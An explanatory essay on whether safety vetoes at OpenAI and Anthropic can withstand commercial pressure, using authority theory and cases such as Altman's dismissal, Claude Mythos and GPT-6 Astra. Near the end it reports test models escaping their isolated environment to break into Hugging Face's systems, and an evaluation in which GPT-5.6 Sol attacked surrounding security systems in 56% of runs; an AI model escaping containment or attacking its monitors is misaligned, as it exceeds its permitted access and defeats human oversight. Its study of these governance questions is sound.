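# Safety vetoes at AI companies: can a power to block releases survive when using it leads to exclusion?

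## What is a safety veto, and what does exclusion mean?

A safety veto is a power to stop or delay the release of an AI model, or a particular use of it, on safety grounds, where the people who want to go ahead cannot simply override the refusal. Such powers matter most at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which protections each dangerous capability requires and who decides. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy.

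A company can lose sales to competitors when it withholds a model or sets conditions that a customer dislikes. Whether a power to refuse can survive those losses became a practical question in early 2026, when the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company declined to lift two limits on military use of its models.

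### Vetoes and weaker powers

Many arrangements that look like a safety veto on an organisation chart are weaker than one, most commonly because the safety group can only give advice. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, for example, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough and recommends for or against deployment. The passages of the company's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) leave all final decisions to the chief executive or the chief executive's designate, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive can therefore release a model that the group recommended against.

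If the safety team has a right to be consulted, decision-makers must hear it out before acting, but they can then do as they like.

A right to publish findings affects a release through other people's reactions. Some frontier developers have promised places to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They can report what they find but cannot stop a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare such an evaluator to an auditor whose findings arrive after the training run. A company that fears a bad report may well hold a model back, but the company makes that decision and can reverse it.

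A right to delay is the hardest case to classify. It amounts to a veto when the person who imposes the delay also decides when it ends. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes how a single American project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) should govern itself. Under the proposal, any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, but longer pauses would need sign-off from increasingly senior people. A junior engineer would have only a right to delay, because the halt would lapse unless someone more senior extended it. The board's position would be different, because technical teams would have to present it with an argued case for safety before training resumed.

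Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction. They ask who can stop a system, and don't count anyone who can only recommend stopping it, request a delay or publish concerns. They also ask whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on, which is a much harder test to pass.

A safety veto can bind either the company or its customers. An internal veto lets a board, committee or officer hold back the company's own releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Fortune (2025) describes as a four-person panel, can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). A contractual veto is a term in a supply contract that lets the company forbid a customer from using its model in certain ways. Anthropic's two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous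 weapons, were contractual vetoes. The company's chief executive defended them publicly in February 2026 (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

Colleagues and investors who oppose an internal veto may have some say over who sits on the committee and what its rules are. A customer who opposes a contractual veto usually has no such say but can leave.

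### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person can have the first without the second, which the paper attributes to unequal information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will let it stand if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

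In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. The superior's best project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's best project is worth b to him. By investigating, the superior learns what every project is worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and a higher probability takes more effort. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. The subordinate has real authority only when he alone learns this. She then accepts his proposal, because a blind guess would probably turn out worse for her.

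This has an awkward consequence for his motivation. Write β for the fraction of b that he can expect from her favourite project. His expected payoff is then

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e),

where g(e) is what the investigation costs him. His own effort earns him something only through the middle term, which covers the cases where she has stayed ignorant. He therefore works up to the point where (1 − E)b equals the marginal cost of more effort, and the likelier she is to be informed, the sooner he stops. Suppose b is 1 and the cost is e². If she never looks into the matter, he investigates until he has a 50% chance of finding the answer. If she is informed half the time, he stops at 25%.

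If he has the formal right to decide, she can no longer overrule him. The condition becomes (1 − βE)b, and with β at one half and the same E, his effort rises back to 37.5%. These numbers hold her effort fixed for simplicity. Aghion and Tirole show that the effect has the same direction when both adjust their effort. Delegation raises the subordinate's effort and lowers the superior's, but the superior loses some control.

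If the safety team is the subordinate and the chief executive is the superior, the worry is that a team whose objections can be overridden has less reason to spend weeks looking for dangers. The basic model fits this case only loosely, because it assumes that each party's favourite project still leaves the other better off than doing nothing, whereas a safety veto matters precisely when one side thinks doing nothing is better. Aghion and Tirole also point out an exception. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. A safety framework moves some questions into that category, because a list of required tests makes it clear whether the staff ran them, but finding a danger that nobody has listed yet remains outside it.

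*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) tested a version of the model on laboratory subjects playing for money. The superior could keep the right to decide or hand it over, and then both players chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set their chance of learning what the projects were worth. The model's broad predictions about who works harder under which arrangement held up, but it did not predict how many subordinates would stop trying. Between 30% and 50% of them, depending on the version of the game, made no effort at all, even though a little effort cost very little and was almost always worth making. The paper suggests that the reason is regret, since finding the answer and then watching someone else ignore it feels worse than never having looked. Those percentages shouldn't be applied to safety researchers, who may care about the answer for its own sake, but the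 experiment gives some reason to think that the theory understates the discouragement.

Holding the formal right to stop a release doesn't solve the problem either. A safety committee with that right is the superior, but its subordinates, the engineers who built the model, know more about it. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a superior rubber-stamps more when she has too much to oversee or when the decision is urgent, so she investigates less when a product's useful life is shorter. Frontier models go out of date quickly, which puts a safety committee under the same pressure.

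The engineers may also have reasons to keep quiet. In the model, a subordinate volunteers information that would help his superior investigate only if he gains more from her being well informed than from getting his own way while she isn't (β > e). A product team that expects a refusal gains more from keeping the committee uninformed. A committee that depends on that team for its facts can therefore have a complete formal veto but very little control.

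### What exclusion takes away

Exclusion is the loss of access to a customer, a market, capital or staff because someone used a veto.

The simplest form of exclusion is losing a customer. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A company can also choose to cut off customers, as Anthropic did with firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei puts the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, but Anthropic chose which firms to cut off and could estimate the loss beforehand. When a customer cuts off the company instead, the customer decides how far the exclusion goes.

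Exclusion may go well beyond the original contract, in which case the company loses a market. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which allows the government to shut the supplier out of contracts. According to Mondaq, the first order required every military contractor, supplier and partner to sever commercial ties with the company. "Exclude" is a term of American procurement law: a 2018 statute lets agencies exclude a source from subcontracts as well as direct contracts, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the exclusion an appeals court upheld in September 2026 covers work for the Defense Department but not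 for the rest of the federal government. Even so, a company that sells to defence contractors could lose much more from such a finding than one agreement with one department.

The withdrawal of capital is harder to observe, because investors can act on a veto before anyone uses it. Ahead of Anthropic's planned share offering, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. No investor has withdrawn money in this case, but a company that hears this from prospective shareholders knows roughly how a long delay would affect its share price. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that much of the money is already committed. They cite an estimate of up to $517 billion in computing agreements that Anthropic entered over eleven months, many of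 them lasting years. Those payments would still be due while a finished model sat unreleased.

Staff might leave a company that blocks releases too often and join a rival where their work reaches users. They might also leave a company that shows too little restraint. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems. Exclusion covers only departures that a refusal provokes, so his does not count.

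### How a company loses a veto

There are three ways to lose a safety veto: someone removes its holder, someone rewrites its rule, or the business goes to a company that does not refuse it.

Removal includes dismissing someone, letting their term expire, or cutting off an outside checker's pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension, and the same questions apply to a committee member or a safety officer.

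Rewriting the rules is less noticeable, since the same people keep the same titles but have less power to block. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to a second framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The campaign says this framework omits the older one's commitment to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability, and mostly covers models released externally. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect, so OpenAI hasn't completed any such rewriting. But the newer, narrower framework is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law if it fails to comply. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must notify California's Attorney General before materially changing the Safety and Security Committee's authority. This makes it difficult to rewrite that authority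 quietly, though the memorandum doesn't require the Attorney General's consent.

The veto holder and the rule can both survive while the customer gets what the company refused from a rival, which is called substitution. Amodei's statement allowed for this by offering to help the Defense Department move smoothly to another provider. How much substitution matters depends on what the veto was for. If Anthropic wanted to avoid supplying a product it considered unsafe or wrong for the purpose, it still achieves that when a rival takes the contract. But if the aim was that nobody should use AI for mass domestic surveillance, the veto fails once a rival agrees to provide it. Similarly, Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer that pauses releases alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

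A veto is sustainable if the power still exists, and is still usable, after someone has used it and suffered for it. Anyone with access to the documents can check whether the power still exists. It is much harder to establish whether it is still usable, because a committee that saw the consequences of its last refusal may decide never to refuse again, without any change to the documents. Aghion and Tirole face the same difficulty when they consider measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates. Subordinates who expect to be overruled stop making proposals, so the count has to allow for self-censorship.

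This is also why an unused veto is hard to interpret. It may be working as a deterrent, with engineers fixing problems early because they know the committee could stop them. There may have been nothing to stop. Or the veto may have no force, and everyone inside the company may know it. An outsider would see no stops on record in any of these cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact", which seems right. But they don't want people to treat the number of stops as a score either. Frequent stops could mean a vigilant checker or sloppy work earlier on. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary.

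A veto may have been used even if there is no public record of it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in court that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, and that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that when and why this happened remains largely unknown.

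The lack of pushback is encouraging, but Aghion and Tirole give a reason not to rely on it too heavily. They consider a superior who lets subordinates go ahead and reverses them only when the stakes are high enough to justify the trouble. A chief executive who would have to fight the board to override a safety committee is in much the same position, and would sensibly accept a short delay to a minor model. We can't infer from a run of low-stakes, uncontested delays how the same chief executive would respond to a refusal that threatened the company's largest contract or its lead over a rival.

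## Who at AI companies can stop a release, and who can overrule them?

Whether such a refusal would hold depends on who has the right to make it and who could reverse it. At most AI companies, outsiders can't tell. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most left it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to examine because two state attorneys general published the main terms they negotiated over OpenAI's structure, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names the officials who approve a release.

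| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent's board, as well as the company's own leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in one situation, also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What triggers a stop | The committee's judgement, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | A judgement that the risk assessment is inadequate or that the benefits don't justify the risks |
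| Who appoints and dismisses | The nonprofit's board chooses the committee | The policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer; the trust elects most directors |
| Who can overrule | Nobody in the business, on paper; the nonprofit's board could change the committee's powers after notifying California | The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two officials |
| Disclosure | An annual public report on the company's mission, with no duty to list refusals | A risk report every three to six months, with no duty to list refusals |

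### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the power to stop a release began with the whole board and later passed to a committee. Under the first Preparedness Framework, issued in December 2023, a technical team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. Executives decided what to release, and the board had the right to reverse their decisions. Under this arrangement, a bad release would go ahead unless the board noticed the problem and acted.

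The Safety and Security Committee started with less power than that. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would be reviewing. Four months later, the committee gained some authority and Altman was no longer a member. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All four sat on OpenAI's board, as OpenAI had noted when Kolter joined the board.

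The committee, "with the full board", could now delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. That wording left unclear whether the committee's four members could do this if the rest of the board disagreed.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made the committee's authority a commitment to outsiders. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, and it first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Delaware's attorney general was involved because, under state law, that office represents a nonprofit's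 beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

Both agreements place the committee in the Foundation, not the business, and neither makes the committee's power to halt releases depend on the full board. The memorandum with the California Attorney General also requires a contract between the Foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. On an ordinary reading, an approval right is stronger than the board's old right of reversal, because the business must get approval before it acts.

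The agreements also help the committee stay informed. Kolter cannot be a director of the business, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings. He must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information they get. This only partly solves the problem that Aghion and Tirole describe, of a superior who has formal authority but lacks the facts, because the directors may not know what the engineers have found.

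On safety and security matters, the business's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. But a director who sincerely believed that a quick release would benefit humanity could still vote for it.

The agreements give the committee's members little protection from the Foundation's board. California's memorandum named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it set no term of office and no conditions for removing him. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission for the business. It must also give notice before a material change to the committee's authority, but with no minimum period. The Foundation can appoint and remove the business's directors only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can choose to give up. If OpenAI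 broke the terms, however, California could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

A bigger weakness is that the Foundation and the business have nearly the same directors. A September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the business's board. The other members of his committee were therefore overseeing a company whose board they sat on. Two people who joined both boards that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

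The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI at the US Commerce Department. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the business's board. Most of the business's directors still sit on both boards, so they could use their Foundation votes to choose a more accommodating committee if they wanted one.

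The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its share of OpenAI at about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and reported that the company did not answer questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent. A long delay that lowered OpenAI's value would shrink the Foundation's endowment. Directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' interests when they decide on safety, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director might argue that the Foundation's wealth is a legitimate consideration because it pays for the mission, including work like curing diseases.

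The scope of the committee's approval right is also unclear. California's attorney general must receive the contract that contains it, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. The company also hadn't explained what counts as a safety and security decision. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A power to halt releases wouldn't help in such a case, but a right to approve safety decisions during development might, if the committee has that right and learns of the problem in time. The public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

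The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. On paper, the business must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read this as a denial of the committee's authority. Still, part-time directors would struggle to contradict an engineering team's assessment if they had nobody to check it.

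OpenAI's policies give the committee a smaller role than the memorandum does. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, executives make the final decision and the committee "provides oversight". Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer document for legal compliance, OpenAI's lawyers manage revisions and staff present material ones to the committee "for oversight", a weaker requirement than approval. More than a year after the restructuring, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety determinations that "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

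These descriptions can be reconciled with the memorandum, because executives can make a decision that is final within the business and the committee can then block it. But an employee who read only the company's policies might not realise that the committee has this power. When OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the head of safety systems explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and the account did not mention the committee.

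### Anthropic

Anthropic leaves most release decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who implements its scaling policy. Specialists draft a risk report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it before it goes to these two. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans for development or release. After approving the report, they share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders and elects most of Anthropic's directors.

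Since both officials have to approve a release, either can presumably block it, which would give the officer an internal veto. But Anthropic's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts, or whether the board must agree to a dismissal. A chief executive can usually replace a member of staff. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, but refusing to sign off on a model isn't reporting a breach.

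The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The policy is about catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems, so this review wouldn't by itself give the officer a say over a contractual limit on domestic surveillance.

Anthropic may argue that releasing a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risks (the policy calls this a marginal risk analysis). If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the two executives can't decide alone, and the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This seems like the right place for an extra check, because a company can nearly always point to a less careful rival. But the policy doesn't give the board or the trust the job of deciding whether the argument played a major role, and it makes the officer responsible for "judgment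 calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer may therefore decide whether the board and the trust get a vote on a report that the officer has already approved.

The timing of the reports weakens this check further. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy requires the board's and the trust's approval only for risk reports, so a model could come out between reports without a new vote by either body.

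The trust's other powers under the policy mostly concern information. Since a revision in April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. The trust has no general power to halt a release. It also can't block changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer propose and the board approves after consulting the trust. In February 2026, a rewrite of the policy dropped the commitment to pause that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes in earlier versions. The board could approve another rewrite like that without the trust's consent.

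The trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. Under the share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, while a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore can't replace most of the directors for delaying a profitable model, and they can't outvote the founders either. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

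Anthropic's structure leaves its leaders well placed to be cautious if they want to be, but it does much less to stop them from overruling a refusal to release a model. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, wanted to release a model against the officer's advice, the board could stop him, but it would have to learn of the plan in time and be willing to overrule or dismiss him. The trust would have to replace directors first, and the model would probably be on sale by the time the new ones took their seats.

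### How outsiders grade these arrangements

SaferAI's grading is a useful check on this kind of close reading because the graders applied the same test to every company. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score. The criteria are drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions.

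Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance. The graders calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, so governance is where the typical company is furthest behind what its competitors have already promised to do. SaferAI's researchers suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI don't exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for poor governance than for poor risk analysis.

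Two of the governance criteria bear directly on who can block a release. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the criterion for involving internal auditors, who could check whether staff followed the policy. The graders found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company broke a commitment.

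The scores measure what companies have written down, and the graders acknowledge that actual practice may differ. They checked whether each commitment was present but did not judge its quality. Anthropic scored 75% for describing the officer's role, but the officer could still be easy to dismiss. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author on the proposal that supplied the benchmark, so anyone who disagrees with the proposal has reason to disagree with the scores. The grading dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. It covers only safety frameworks, so it misses the agreements with the attorneys general, which give the OpenAI committee most of its power. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a wider range of company practices, with 33 indicators in six areas, but examines the frameworks in less detail.

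### Does a veto change who gets the job?

A grader can give a company credit for creating a powerful position, but the power may affect whom the company appoints. Executives who are free to ignore advice lose little by hiring a severe critic, and the appointment may improve the company's reputation. If the critic has a veto, executives can't correct the critic's mistakes, so even those who care about safety might prefer someone who seldom refuses. A cautious adviser without a veto could therefore do more good than a compliant official with one.

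Suppose that an adviser would object to a fraction a of the releases that are truly dangerous, and that executives follow the advice with probability p. The adviser prevents a fraction pa of those releases. If a veto holder would refuse a fraction v of them, the adviser does more good whenever

pa > v.

An adviser without a veto can prevent more dangerous releases than an official who has one. For example, an adviser who objects to 90% of dangerous releases and persuades the executives half the time prevents 45% of them, while an official who vetoes only 30% prevents 30%.

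The weak point in this argument is its assumption that p is constant. Executives will listen to an adviser when a delay would do the company little harm, but much less when it would lose them a large contract or their lead over a rival. If p fell to 10% in those cases, the same adviser would prevent only 9% of the dangerous releases, and the official would do better as long as he kept refusing 30%. But an official whom the executives chose for being agreeable may also give way when the stakes rise. The adviser might put in less effort too, as many subordinates did in the experiment by Fehr and colleagues.

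A company can also make a veto holder less dependent on its executives by letting someone else choose who holds the veto. Anthropic has done this for most of its directors but apparently not for its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has formally given the choice to the Foundation's board, but most of that board's members are also directors of the business.

OpenAI's recent choices don't fit well with the argument that using a veto leads to exclusion. The chief executive left the safety committee as it gained the power to delay releases, and two years later the Foundation gave a board seat to Christiano, who is openly alarmed. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce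 the risk to an acceptable level. A company that wanted only compliant people near a veto would be unlikely to pick him.

But Christiano's appointment came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and shortly before its deadline for finding a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. It may reflect the pressure on OpenAI that autumn more than how the company will fill the next vacancy. He is also one member of a committee whose voting rules OpenAI hasn't published. If the committee decides by majority, he can stop a release only by persuading colleagues who may be much less worried than he is. Appointing him would then carry little more risk for the executives than hiring him as an adviser.

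## Has a release been held back on safety grounds, and at what cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back on safety grounds, but no board, committee or officer is confirmed to have stopped a release that the executives wanted. The known delays lasted weeks or a few months, and executives chose most of them. The clearest case of an AI company's board overruling its chief executive was about his job rather than a model, and the board backed down within five days.

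### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board's stated reason, quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but the directors gave no examples.

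The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote on its board. But Microsoft, the largest investor, could offer people jobs. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. In an open letter, OpenAI employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

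The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 wasn't a safety veto. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company afterwards, said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board could hardly have vetoed releases, because it didn't always know about them in advance.

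The directors lost because the staff could take their knowledge to another company, leaving the board in control of very little. Employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A board could still win a dispute over a single model. The directors explained themselves badly, and firing a popular chief executive gives people a much stronger reason to leave than delaying a release by a month. A board that could point to a specific, documented danger would probably keep more staff on its side. Still, D'Angelo, who now sits on the safety committee, has seen how quickly employees can reverse a board's decision.

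### The open-weight model

OpenAI's next well-known delay involved an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. In June 2025, Altman postponed its release for research reasons. On July 11, days before the new release date, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that the company couldn't take the model back after publishing it.

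OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, after a second delay of about three weeks. During testing, the company trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user could achieve with the same methods. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions fell short of the "High" capability level, at which the company's policy requires extra safeguards.

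The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a large open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement, and Alibaba and Z.ai released theirs before the end of July. OpenAI lost some standing with developers but hardly any revenue, because it was giving its model away. The timing also makes the motive hard to check, since a company that wants a few more weeks to improve a model against new competition could say it needed them for safety testing. In this case, OpenAI did publish the tests.

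### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview involved a more valuable product. The company announced the model on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale. Willison (2026), an independent developer, reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted software companies to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools, and Willison thought the restriction was necessary.

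Anthropic gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available but hoped eventually to offer similar models to everyone.

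General customers waited about two months for a version of Mythos. In June, Anthropic released a safer one, which the company's head of product management for research described as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The date when a competitor caught up is less clear. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI launched a model with comparable hacking abilities, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, five months after the Mythos announcement. An earlier competitor may have been close enough for some customers, but OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower for cybersecurity. If Astra was the first real equivalent, Anthropic's safer version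 was on sale about three months before customers could get the same thing elsewhere, so Anthropic could delay its release with little risk of losing customers to an equivalent model.

The effect on revenue is uncertain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it only has to supply the computing. For usage the credits don't cover, partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it writes, which is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7 according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic was therefore earning something from the restricted model, though presumably less than from a general release.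 It may not have had the computing power to serve everyone anyway. According to a May 2026 Fortune headline, the company was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope with its growth.

The restriction was also good publicity, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is a very effective way to advertise it. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that people have sometimes dismissed AI companies' warnings as marketing. The vulnerabilities were real, so Anthropic had a sound reason for the restriction, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a delay that brought no publicity. There is no sign that the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board had to force the decision on the chief executive. Amodei himself doesn't want to rely on companies' restraint. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites Mythos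 Preview as evidence of the risks and argues that the government should have the power to block a dangerous model.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but it must reduce the risks sufficiently during development as well as before release. Its executives judge what is sufficient.

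On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios.

The evidence for the rating was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which company experts had the model attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34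 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, but to its credit it chose the higher one, which made a release harder.

The same executives then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

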